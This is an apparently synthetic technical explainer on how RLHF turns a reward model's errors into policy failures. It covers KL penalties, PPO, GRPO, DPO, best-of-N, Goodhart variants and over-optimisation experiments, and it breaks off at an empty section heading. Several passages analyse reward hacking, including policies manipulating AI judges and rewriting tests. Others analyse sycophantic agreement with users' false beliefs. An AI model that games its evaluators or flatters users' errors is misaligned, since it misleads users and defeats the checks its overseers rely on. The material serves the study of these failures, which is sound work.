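# Reward errors in RLHF and whether a different training objective can contain them

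## How RLHF turns human judgements into a reward and a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning model using people's judgements of its outputs. It suits tasks where nobody can write down a formula for a good output but most people can tell a better one from a worse one. Researchers developed it on simulated robots and Atari games, then applied it to text summarisation, and by 2022 were using it to turn language models that only continue a text into assistants that follow instructions. People compare outputs, a second model learns to predict their comparisons and gives every output a score, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more probable. The score only approximates what people want. Developers who worry about the difference can try to improve the score or change how training uses it.

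A language model's policy, π(y|x), is the probability distribution it assigns to possible outputs y given a prompt x. RLHF starts from a base policy, π0, a model trained on a large body of text and then, usually, on example answers (supervised fine-tuning). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, gave the recipe its standard form when they built OpenAI's InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and used some 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for comparisons and 31,000, without any human labels, for reinforcement learning. Labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Developers have since extended the recipe. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook still being revised, describes current versions that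 combine preference training with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and the merging of several specialist models into one.

### Fitting a score to comparisons

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine outputs per prompt, so each ranking yielded six to 36 pairs.

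To turn pairs into scores, developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength p and sets the probability that item 1 beats item 2 at p1/(p1 + p2). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, p = exp(U), and dividing through gives

P(y1 preferred to y2 | x) = σ(U(x, y1) − U(x, y2)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

Two outputs with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, while an output that leads by one point has a 73% chance of being chosen and one that leads by three points has a 95% chance. The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of a next token. Training adjusts it to minimise −log σ(U(x, y_c) − U(x, y_r)), averaged over the data, where y_c is the output that the labeller chose and y_r is the other one. This loss is close to zero when the chosen output leads by a wide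 margin, and it grows roughly linearly with the margin when the other output leads.

The resulting number is the proxy reward, U, which training optimises. The true reward, V, is how good the output is by the standard the designers care about, and it cannot be measured directly during training. The reward error for an output is X = U − V. (Liu and colleagues define it with the opposite sign.) The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so adding the same constant to the score of every output for a prompt changes no prediction, and comparisons cannot fix the zero point of U. X therefore has a meaning only once U and V share a zero and a scale, and only errors that differ between outputs for the same prompt matter.

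These errors need not be large on typical outputs. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In a separate test, Ouyang and colleagues found that reward models predicted the choices of labellers in their training data with 72.4% accuracy and those of held-out labellers with 69.6%. A reward model therefore predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller's choice would have. But these figures are averages over the outputs that labellers saw, most of which came from supervised models, so they are weak evidence about outputs those models hardly ever produced.

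An invented prompt with three possible answers makes the point in numbers.

| Answer | Base probability | U | V | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.29 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Exploit | 0.01 | 3 | −1 | 4 |

The reward model scores two answers correctly but greatly overrates the exploit. It predicts that a person would prefer the exploit to the good answer with probability σ(2), or 88%, while the true rewards imply 12%. But if labellers compare pairs drawn from the base policy, only about 2% of the pairs contain the exploit, so the error would barely change the reward model's measured accuracy. Averaged over the base policy, U is 0.32 and V is 0.28.

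U need not come from a learned reward model. For mathematics and programming, developers often use a rule-based check, which compares the final answer with a known one or runs the code against unit tests and gives 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Lambert writes that most such set-ups do without a learned reward model because models are robust to over-optimisation in these domains. That seems too strong as a general claim, because a function can pass the tests without being correct. Lambert's example tests a Fibonacci function at the inputs 0, 1 and 10, so a function that returned 55 for every input above 1 would earn full reward. Liu and colleagues add that such checks usually measure quality narrowly and leave out things like safety and tone.

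The other common source is a language model used as a judge. Developers give it the prompt, the outputs and written instructions, then use its verdict as a score or as a label for training a reward model. This costs far less than paying people, but U now approximates the judge's preferences, which only approximate human ones. The standard judging prompt that Lambert reproduces tells the judge to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants, which suggests that its designers expected these to bias the verdict.

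### Raising the expected score

Reinforcement learning for language models usually treats a whole output as one action that earns one reward. The quantity to maximise is the expected proxy reward,

J(θ) = E[U(x, y)], with x drawn from the training prompts and y from πθ(·|x),

where θ stands for the model's parameters. This is the average score of what the model currently produces. Nobody can sum over every possible text, so developers estimate from samples how J changes with θ. The identity ∇π = π·∇log π makes this possible, because it turns the gradient of the sum Σ π(y|x)·U(x, y) back into an average over sampled outputs:

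∇J = E[U(x, y)·∇log πθ(y|x)].

This is the policy gradient, which is calculated without using V. Each training step samples an output, finds the parameter change that would make that output more probable, and moves the parameters in that direction in proportion to the score.

In practice, developers replace U with the advantage A = U − b, where the baseline b depends only on the prompt. Because probabilities sum to one, ∇log π averages to zero under the policy, so subtracting b leaves the expected gradient unchanged. It also makes the gradient estimate much less noisy. With the base-policy average of 0.32 as the baseline, the advantages in the three-answer example are −0.32 for the ordinary answer, 0.68 for the good one and 2.68 for the exploit. A sampled exploit therefore gets about four times the weight of a sampled good answer in the gradient, although it initially appears only once in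 a hundred samples.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, can take several gradient steps on each batch of samples. It estimates the baseline with a second network, the critic. For each token (a word or piece of a word), it also tracks the ratio ρ between the token's current probability and its probability when the model generated the batch. PPO maximises the smaller of ρA and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A, where A is the token's advantage and the clip holds ρ within a small distance ε of 1. Once ρ exceeds 1 + ε for a token with positive advantage, the token's gradient vanishes until the next batch; the same happens when ρ falls below 1 − ε for a token with negative advantage. The clip limits each step relative to the most recent policy, not the base policy, so many permitted steps can still add up to a large change. The clip has no effect when developers take only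 one gradient step per batch, as Lambert notes they often do, because ρ is still 1 at that step.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning, does without the critic. In the version that the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) sets out, training samples a group of outputs for each prompt and computes

A_i = (U_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

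It then applies PPO's clipped objective. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) identifies this way of computing advantages as the difference from PPO. Because it divides by the standard deviation, an erroneously high reward does not always produce a larger advantage. In a group of three ordinary answers that score zero and one good answer, the good answer's advantage is 1.73. If the exploit replaces the good answer and scores three times as high, its advantage is also 1.73. But in a group of two ordinary answers, one good answer and one exploit, the good answer's advantage is zero and only the exploit's is positive.

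### The KL-regularised objective

Maximising J alone has a simple solution, which is to put all probability on the highest-scoring output. In the example that output is the exploit. RLHF therefore usually includes a cost for moving away from the base policy:

maximise E[U] − β·KL(π‖π0).

The KL divergence, KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y|x)·log(π(y|x)/π0(y|x)), is the average log ratio of new to old probabilities, taken under the new policy. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The penalty weight β controls how strongly training penalises this divergence. A smaller β means more optimisation pressure, that is, training favours high-scoring outputs more strongly.

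The best policy under this objective has an exact formula, and a short derivation gives it. For one prompt, the objective is a single sum,

Σ π(y)·[U(y) − β·log(π(y)/π0(y))].

Since U(y) equals β·log exp(U(y)/β), the reward fits inside the logarithm, and the sum becomes

−β·Σ π(y)·log[π(y) / (π0(y)·exp(U(y)/β))].

Let Z = Σ π0(y)·exp(U(y)/β), and let π\*(y) = π0(y)·exp(U(y)/β)/Z. The probabilities π\*(y) sum to one, so π\* is itself a policy, and the objective is now β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π\*). The first term does not depend on π. The second reaches its maximum, zero, only when π = π\*. The solution is therefore

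π\*(y|x) = π0(y|x)·exp(U(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The optimal policy multiplies each output's probability under the base policy by exp(U/β), where U is the proxy reward, and divides by a normalizing constant Z. Raising an output's reward by β therefore multiplies its odds against any other output by e, about 2.72. Comparisons determine U only up to an added constant, but that constant cancels in Z and doesn't affect the policy. Because U is the sum of real quality V and error X, the factor equals exp(V/β)·exp(X/β), so a point of error raises an output's probability exactly as much as a point of real quality.

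With β = 1 in the three-answer example, Z is 1.69 and the probabilities are 0.41 for the ordinary answer, 0.47 for the good one and 0.12 for the exploit. Expected proxy reward rises from 0.32 to 0.82, and expected true reward rises from 0.28 to 0.35. The exploit is twelve times as common as before, but the true reward gained from the good answer is larger than the amount lost to the exploit. With a small enough β, the loss would be larger. Actual training uses finite samples and steps, so it only approximates π\*.

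Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same formula but skips the separate reward model. The solution can be rearranged as U = β·log(π\*/π0) + β·log Z, and the Z terms cancel for two outputs to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula then involves only the probabilities of the policy and the base policy, so developers can fit the policy directly to the comparisons. The policy's log ratios still encode the reward, including its errors. Lambert notes in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of the textbook, that methods of this family remain prone to over-optimisation, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls.

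Best-of-N sampling applies optimisation pressure without training. It draws N outputs from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. N controls the strength of the pressure, as 1/β does in the penalised objective. In the example, the exploit appears among sixteen draws about 15% of the time, and best-of-16 returns it whenever it appears. According to Lambert, best-of-N stays much closer to the base policy in KL divergence than PPO does.

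### Changing the reward or changing the objective

A developer who suspects reward errors can try to remove them with reward-side changes, which alter U. These include better comparison data, a larger reward model, an average over several reward models and more thorough unit tests. An objective-side change leaves the source of U untouched and alters what training maximises or how it updates the model. Examples are a penalty on distance from a reference model, a cap on how much reward counts, a different target distribution and a different gradient step. InstructGPT used two objective-side changes, a KL penalty and a term for the probability of ordinary pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues added the second because reinforcement learning had made the model worse on some public benchmarks.

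Fixing errors in the reward is the natural place to start, since training cannot exploit an error that has been fixed. But Lambert considers over-optimisation unavoidable in RLHF because the reward is itself a learned model. If that is right, the choice of objective matters no matter how good reward models become.

The distinction between changing the reward and changing the training objective is practical rather than mathematical. E[U] − β·KL(π‖π0) equals E[U − β·log(π/π0)], so a programmer can keep expected reward as the objective and subtract β·log(π/π0) from each output's score. Ouyang and colleagues did this token by token, while the version of GRPO in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* leaves the reward unchanged and puts the penalty in the training objective. Unlike an ordinary reward term, however, the penalty depends on the current policy's probabilities and adds no information about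 what people want. Liu and colleagues describe methods that are harder to classify, which subtract from U a measure of uncertainty in the reward estimate. Obtaining that measure may well require training several reward models, which is work on the reward, but the decision to penalise uncertain outputs is a choice of objective.

Some developers now omit the KL penalty. Lambert reports that it has become less common as training has shifted towards checkable rewards, and that many reasoning set-ups turn it off. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) is a recent example. It trains models to use tools in mathematics with a reward from a rule-based verifier, and its objective contains no reference to the base policy.

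## How optimisation enlarges a small reward error

In the three-answer example, the reward model misjudges one base-policy output in a hundred. At β = 1, training still does slightly more good than harm, but lowering the penalty weight β reverses this. The table below shows the exact optimal policy π\* as β falls. The numbers are invented, but π\* follows the same formula for a real prompt with countless possible answers.

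| β | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | E[U] | E[V] | Cov(U, V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 1.34 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.35 | −0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 2.07 | −0.28 | −0.88 |
| 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 2.98 | −0.98 | −0.04 |

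Proxy reward rises in every row. True reward peaks at 0.37, drops below the base policy's 0.28 at about β = 0.81 and reaches zero at about β = 0.59. The reward model is the same throughout, and only the frequency of the exploit changes.

That frequency grows very fast as β falls. The exploit scores two points more than the good answer, so π\* multiplies its odds against the good answer by exp(2/β), which is 7 at β = 1, 55 at β = 0.5 and about 3,000 at β = 0.25. The good answer starts out 29 times as likely as the exploit, so it is still more likely at β = 1 but far less likely at β = 0.25. Even if the exploit's base probability were a hundred times smaller, true reward would still reach zero, at β = 0.25 instead of 0.59.

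### When true reward starts to fall

A short calculation locates the turning point. Write t = 1/β for the optimisation pressure, so that π_t(y) = π0(y)·exp(t·U(y))/Z(t). The derivative of log Z(t) is the average of U under π_t, and therefore

d/dt log π_t(y) = U(y) − E[U].

An output gains probability whenever its score exceeds the current average, and its growth rate equals its lead over that average. Multiplying both sides by π_t(y)·V(y) and summing over outputs gives

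d/dt E[V] = E[(U − E[U])·V] = Cov(U, V),

where all averages are under the current policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove this identity for any bounded property of the outputs. With U in place of V, the derivative becomes the variance of U, so expected proxy reward never falls as β shrinks. True reward falls as soon as its covariance with the proxy turns negative.

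Since U = V + X, the covariance of U and V is Var(V) + Cov(X, V). True reward therefore declines only when errors are higher on worse outputs, and by enough that the negative Cov(X, V) outweighs Var(V). Under the base policy, the exploit is too rare for that. U and V have a correlation of 0.69, which a developer might reasonably take as a sign of a decent reward model. At β = 0.5, the correlation is −0.85. A check on base-policy samples measures only the initial slope of the true-reward curve. By β = 0.25, the covariance is close to zero again, but only because the policy produces almost nothing except the exploit, so true reward has little further to fall.

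Best-of-N has a similar formula. Shapira and colleagues show that, if no two sampled outputs tie for the highest score, best-of-N changes E[V] by N times the covariance, under the base policy, between V and q^(N−1), where q is the share of base-policy outputs that score no higher than the output in question. Only the rank of a score matters, not its size. In the example, true reward under best-of-N climbs to 0.79 at N = 8 and does not fall to zero until N = 69. At the same KL divergence as best-of-8 (0.96), a KL-regularised policy has a true reward of only 0.15. Under best-of-N, the exploit's three points make it no more likely to be chosen than 1.01 points would, whereas π\* gives it more probability for every point of its lead. So even with U fixed, the harm an error does depends heavily on the rule that turns scores into probabilities.

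### Noise and extrapolation

Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial mechanisms behind it. The regressional and extremal mechanisms matter most here because they have opposite consequences for true reward.

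Regressional Goodhart needs only an imperfect correlation between proxy and goal. The survey *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height correlates with ability, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player. In the simplest model, the true reward V and the proxy's error X are independent and normally distributed with variance 1 over the base policy's outputs. An output that scores 4 points above average on the proxy then has an expected true reward only 2 points above average. Under π\*, the average proxy reward rises by 2/β and the average true reward by 1/β.

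So half of the apparent gain is real, however small β becomes, and the other half is error. A real gain doesn't depend on the normal distribution. Because π\* multiplies base probabilities by exp(V/β)·exp(X/β), errors that are independent of quality under the base policy stay independent of it. Cov(X, V) remains zero, and Cov(U, V) equals Var(V), which cannot be negative. The argument requires exp(X/β) to have a finite average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

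In extremal Goodhart, optimisation takes the policy outside the range where the proxy tracked the goal. *Embedded Agency* compares this form to extrapolation and the regressional form to interpolation, and describes the extremal form as harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply with little warning. The three-answer example is a case of extremal Goodhart. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem, in which strong optimisation pushes a policy into regions of the output space that the evaluator's training data hardly covered.

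One formula covers both forms. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, writes the reward as a weighted sum of true quality and a spurious feature, something that the preference data reward although it has no intrinsic tie to quality. Translated into V and X, his result is that π\* multiplies the share of outputs with true reward v by

exp(v/β) · E[exp(X/β) | V = v],

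up to a normalising constant, where the average is over base-policy outputs whose true reward is v. If errors have the same distribution at every level of quality, the second factor is a constant and cancels, which leaves the regressional case. If errors run higher among bad outputs, it works against quality. In the example it equals 1 for the ordinary and good answers and exp(4/β) for the exploit, or about 55 at β = 1 and nearly nine million at β = 0.25. Gans concludes that a larger penalty weight limits the amplification of errors, which is true, but it limits the amplification of quality too.

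The causal form can look much like the regressional one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a reward model that learns to reward length because informative answers tend to be long. Selection then yields longer answers that are no better. In the adversarial form, the policy actively manipulates its proxy. The same paper set this form aside because its models were too weak for such strategies, and warned that its measurements might not extend to models that were strong enough. Wang and colleagues now include manipulating AI judges and rewriting tests among the known types of reward hacking. The covariance formula applies to all four forms as long as the score is a fixed function of what the model does.

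### Features that the reward leaves out

Extremal failures can occur when a model leaves out factors that come to dominate the system's behaviour after optimisation, as *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes. A closely related problem in economics is the principal–agent problem, in which someone must design incentives for an agent whose actions are only partly observable. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes that in models of this problem too, optimising measurable proxies can lead agents away from the principal's real aims.

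*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses how much utility can be lost when a proxy reward omits something a person values. In its model, a state of the world has L attributes, and the person's utility (the true reward) increases with each of them. The proxy increases with each attribute it includes, but it includes fewer than L. Because of a resource constraint, increasing one attribute beyond some point means reducing another. An optimiser raises the proxy as far as the constraint allows.

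If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly to raise an included attribute. That would increase the proxy, so the process would not have settled.

Low values of some attributes need not make utility low if the others are high enough. The main theorem therefore gives a condition under which optimisation must push utility below any given level u, whichever attributes the proxy includes. For every u, the feasible states worth at least u must form a closed and bounded set. One of those states then has the highest proxy value among them. From there the optimiser can still trade some of an omitted attribute for an included one, if the omitted attribute can fall low enough. The resulting state has a higher proxy value than any state worth u or more, so it is worth less than u. A process that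 pushes the proxy to its limit eventually passes this point. The condition is also necessary, because where it fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct a proxy that an optimiser can maximise while utility keeps returning to at least u.

Their example is a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best feasible state gives each attribute 5, so utility is 20. Maximising only revenue and engagement quality gives those two about 7.1 each and the others nothing, so utility is 14.1. The simulation starts with high diversity and well-being. Utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. It ends below its starting value whichever two attributes the designers choose as the proxy.

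For RLHF, the theorem is a warning about the limit of unrestricted optimisation, not a forecast for a particular training run. Its model has no base policy and no penalty for moving away from the starting state. It also assumes that attributes compete. An answer of limited length has to trade persuasive detail against caveats, for example, but many qualities of a text don't compete, and the theorem gives no reason to expect those to get worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell read their results as support for limiting an agent's impact on the world and for updating the proxy over time. A KL penalty resembles the limit on impact, while updating the proxy is a change to the reward.

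### Why a nearly correct reward is not enough

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Joar Skalse and co-authors called a proxy unhackable if no change of policy raises expected proxy reward while lowering expected true reward. They proved that almost no imperfect proxies are unhackable when all stochastic policies are available.

A single prompt is enough to show why. Expected reward is then a sum of the outputs' scores, weighted by their probabilities. Starting from any policy that gives every output some probability, some small shift of probability between outputs will raise the expected proxy reward U and lower the expected true reward V, unless U or V is constant across outputs or U is a positive multiple of V plus a constant. With three or more outputs, even a tiny error on one of them will therefore usually make the proxy hackable.

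This definition is too strict to guide practice, because it counts a reward as hackable whenever a harmful shift exists, even if training would not follow it. The normally distributed errors above make U hackable, yet true reward under π\* rises at every β. Skalse and co-authors also found that unhackable pairs of non-constant rewards always exist for a finite set of policies. Restricting which policies training can reach is therefore one way to make an imperfect reward safer, and many changes to the training objective can be read as attempts to do this.

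A reward model with low expected error can still lead to a poor policy. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Lukas Fluri and co-authors, 2024) measures the outcome by regret, the shortfall in true reward against the best available policy. It proves that for a fixed data distribution, a low enough expected error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed level of expected error, however low, some realistic data distributions permit high regret.

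In the example, the expected absolute error of U under the base policy is 0.01 × 4 = 0.04. If every answer has a base probability of at least p, an expected error of δ means the errors sum to at most δ/p, so the regret from maximising U instead of V is also at most δ/p. With p = 0.01 and δ = 0.04 the bound is 4, while the actual regret of always giving the exploit is 2. The bound goes to zero as δ does. For a language model, however, some possible texts have almost no probability, so p is extremely small and no achievable δ makes δ/p small.

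Fluri and co-authors found that similar problems persist when training penalises distance from a reference policy. Suppose the exploit has a base probability of one in a million and a score of 14.2. At β = 1, the optimal policy produces it half the time, although the expected error is now only 0.000015. The extra points barely change the average error because the output is so rare, but its weight in π\* grows exponentially with its score. A score that high may be implausible for a given reward model, but neither the KL penalty nor a low test error rules it out.

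### An error that the base policy already makes often

Rare exploits are not the only danger. Sycophancy is the tendency of a language model to endorse what the user appears to believe even when it is false, and base policies do this regularly. Shapira and colleagues analyse how RLHF makes it more frequent. For a prompt that implies a false belief, let p be the probability that the base policy agrees with the user. Let m1 be the average of exp(U/β) over agreeing outputs and m0 the average over correcting ones. Under π\* the probability of agreement then changes by

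p(1 − p)(m1 − m0)/Z.

Agreement grows whenever m1 exceeds m0. When optimisation pressure is weak, this happens if agreeing outputs have a higher mean score than the others. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the base policy is equally likely to agree or not, and close to zero when it almost always does one or the other, so a model that reliably corrects a misconception has little sycophancy to amplify.

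A simple case shows how this differs from the exploit. If the base policy agrees half the time, and the reward model gives every agreeing output one point more than every correcting one, the optimised policy agrees 88% of the time at β = 0.5. Its KL divergence is 0.33, against 2.2 for the three-answer policy at the same β. No output has doubled in probability, so an objective that guards against rare outputs would have little effect.

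Shapira and colleagues trace the extra reward for agreement to the labellers. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the labellers' choices exactly, the learned reward is higher on average for agreeing outputs than for correcting ones if and only if the labellers' mean log-odds of preferring the agreeing output are positive. Labellers can prefer agreement in most comparisons without meeting this condition, because a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many weak preferences for agreement.

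The study tested how often public reward models favour agreement, using questions from standard factual benchmarks in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. For each prompt, the reward models scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting outputs. The agreeing outputs had the higher mean score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, best-of-N sampling from another model increased agreement as N grew, while on the others it reduced agreement. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the supervised model it came from.

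The best-of-N result is more informative because the sign of the reward gap predicted the direction of change on both sets of prompts. The 30–40% figure is less certain. The experimenters produced the two kinds of output by giving the generating model different instructions, so some of the gap may reflect a preference for an encouraging style. They also did not control for length. Their theory has a limit under strong optimisation pressure. In a counterexample they constructed, agreement has the higher mean score, but a few honest corrections score so highly that they dominate m0 at small β and reverse the drift.

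### Two true rewards, one trained policy

Training favours the exploit because of an error on a rare output, and sycophancy because of an error on common ones. In both cases U contains only the sum of quality and error. Suppose the third answer in the example is instead an unusually good one that the base policy seldom produces, with V = 3. The base policy and the proxy are unchanged, and the comparison data may well be too, because a labeller who ranks nine sampled outputs has a 91% chance of not seeing the third answer. Training at β = 0.25 then yields the policy in the last row of the table, with a true reward of 2.98 instead of −0.98. A method that held the third answer at 1% to prevent the loss from an exploit would also prevent this gain.

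This is an identification problem, meaning that the available information fits more than one answer. An objective-side method computes a policy from the base policy, the proxy, the data and its own settings, so it produces the same policy for any two true rewards compatible with those inputs. For any trained policy that differs from the base policy, some true reward V makes it worse than the base policy. One example is V = 1 for every output that lost probability in training and V = 0 for the rest. Unless the data or a further assumption rules out that V, only the base policy itself is certain to do no worse than the base policy.

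More comparisons narrow the possibilities, but only where the compared outputs differ. Liu and colleagues show that when a reward is a weighted sum of features, comparisons can identify only the combinations of weights that affect differences in reward. If no compared pair differs in some feature, its weight has to come from something else. More labels also don't help if the labellers favour the error, as with sycophancy.

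Errors can also occur among outputs with equal scores. Wang and colleagues note that a flawed evaluator may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same reward. They expect training to move towards such blind spots because high scores are easier to obtain there. Under the formula for π\*, however, two outputs with equal scores keep the same relative odds as under the base policy. If training does favour the fabrication over the proof, the cause is how it approximates π\*. In either case, changing β cannot distinguish the proof from the fabrication.

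Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of outputs that agree with a false belief, just large enough to keep such agreement at its base rate. The resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF policy among those no more sycophantic than the base policy. But this remedy requires a detector for such agreement, so someone must already know which outputs the reward error favours.

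An objective-side method has no such detector, and any guarantee for it rests on a general assumption about where errors lie. There are four main candidates:

- Errors lie on outputs that are rare under the base policy. This is true of the exploit and false of sycophancy.
- Errors lie at the top of the reward scale. This too fits the exploit, but a sycophantic answer needs only to score somewhat more than a correction.
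- Errors lie at sharp optima, where a small change to the model's parameters would lose most of the reward. The three-answer example has no parameters, so it cannot illustrate this one.
- Errors lie where several reward models disagree. Shapira and colleagues found similar shares of agreement-favouring prompts for three reward models with between 0.4 and 7 billion parameters. Similar shares need not mean the same prompts, but reward models trained on similarly biased comparisons could easily agree on the error.

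## Over-optimisation in experiments and in released models

The formulas for π\* show that true reward can fall while proxy reward rises. Finding out whether this happens in practice requires a true reward that can be measured throughout training. Having people judge enough outputs at every stage would cost too much, so most experimenters choose a standard they can compute, treat it as the true reward, train on an imperfect version of it, and score outputs against the original as training proceeds.

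### A large reward model in place of people

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton set this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used the score from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and called it the gold reward. In each pair of outputs, they labelled the one with the higher gold reward as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, with best-of-N and separately with PPO. All but one of the experiments ran without a KL penalty.

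Gold reward first rose and then fell under both methods. Two formulas with fitted constants a and b describe the curves in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, with gold reward defined as zero at the base policy. The other rows of the table follow from these formulas.

| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | d(a − b·d) | d(a − b·log d) |
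| Value of d at the peak | a/(2b) | exp(a/b − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | a²/(4b) | b·exp(a/b − 1) |
| KL at which the whole gain is lost | 4 times the KL at the peak | 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

The experimenters chose the best-of-N formula when they had data only up to N = 1,000 (a KL of about 6), and it went on to predict the results up to N = 60,000 (a KL of about 10). The formula for reinforcement learning is less secure. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it cannot hold for very small changes, and the experimenters settled on it because the alternatives fitted worse.

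Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward, and most of the constant b, to extremal Goodhart, because gold reward would have kept rising if the errors had been independent and normally distributed. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so gold reward peaked higher and further from the base policy. More comparisons also helped, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as much data gave a substantially better result, but going through the same data four times instead of once made no difference.

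Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the smaller one because it started from a higher level, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

In the one experiment with a KL penalty, gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from the base policy. At a given KL, the penalised policies had a higher proxy reward but no higher gold reward. A larger penalty weight β made the run settle at an earlier point on the same curve. A penalty can therefore preserve the gains by holding a run near its peak gold reward, but here stopping training at the right step would have worked equally well. The finding comes from a single set-up with mostly default PPO settings, and Gao and colleagues warned that it could be particularly sensitive to such settings.

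The curves also don't show the gold model's own errors, such as high scores for answers that only appear to do what the user wanted. The proxies were trained on its labels and shared its architecture, so an output that a proxy and the gold model both overrate looks like a success.

### How far more comparisons move the peak

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the best-of-N part on a larger scale to find out how the peak depends on the amount of data. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters and their proxies have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 sampled outputs per prompt.

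The highest gold reward that best-of-N reached grew roughly in proportion to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence that growth is slow is stronger than the evidence that it follows a square root. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) increases by only 40%.

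A theoretical model accounts for this. If true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a policy within a KL budget K can improve on the base policy by at most the smaller of σ√(2K) and σ√(2·log(1 + 2pM)), where p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. The budget should therefore grow with log M, because a smaller budget wastes information in the comparisons and a larger one adds no further gain. However, the model does not explain why true reward falls. In its constructions, the proxy is the best possible estimate of true reward given the data, and optimising such an estimate harder never lowers expected true reward. True reward can fall only if the proxy is systematically wrong about some outputs.

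The experiment also provides little evidence about extreme policies, because Aouad and colleagues did no reinforcement learning. They selected or reweighted outputs that the base policy had already produced, and an output with a base probability of one in a million has less than a 1% chance of appearing among 8,192 samples.

### Preference training without a separate reward model

DPO and similar methods fit the policy directly to comparisons, so there is no proxy score to watch rise during training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for over-optimisation in DPO and two of these similar methods, IPO and SLiC. IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one that aims at a fixed margin, and SLiC stops widening the gap once the preferred answer leads by enough. They trained Pythia language models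 of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β for each method. GPT-4 judged how often the models' summaries were better than those in the dataset.

Win rates rose and then fell as KL increased. The runs that moved furthest from the base policy did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The formula for reinforcement learning in the table above fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, although a quadratic in d fitted them about as well.

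The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest and deteriorated almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no over-optimisation. In these methods the policy is also the reward model, so this effect of size is consistent with the earlier experiments, in which policy size mattered little but larger reward models were more robust. A DPO or SLiC model's accuracy at ranking pairs of answers had almost no relation to its win rate, so a developer could not have found the peak from the usual training statistics. A correction for length changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not remove the decline. GPT-4's verdict is also a proxy, so the curves would not show any flaw that GPT-4 favours.

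### Other rewards and other curves

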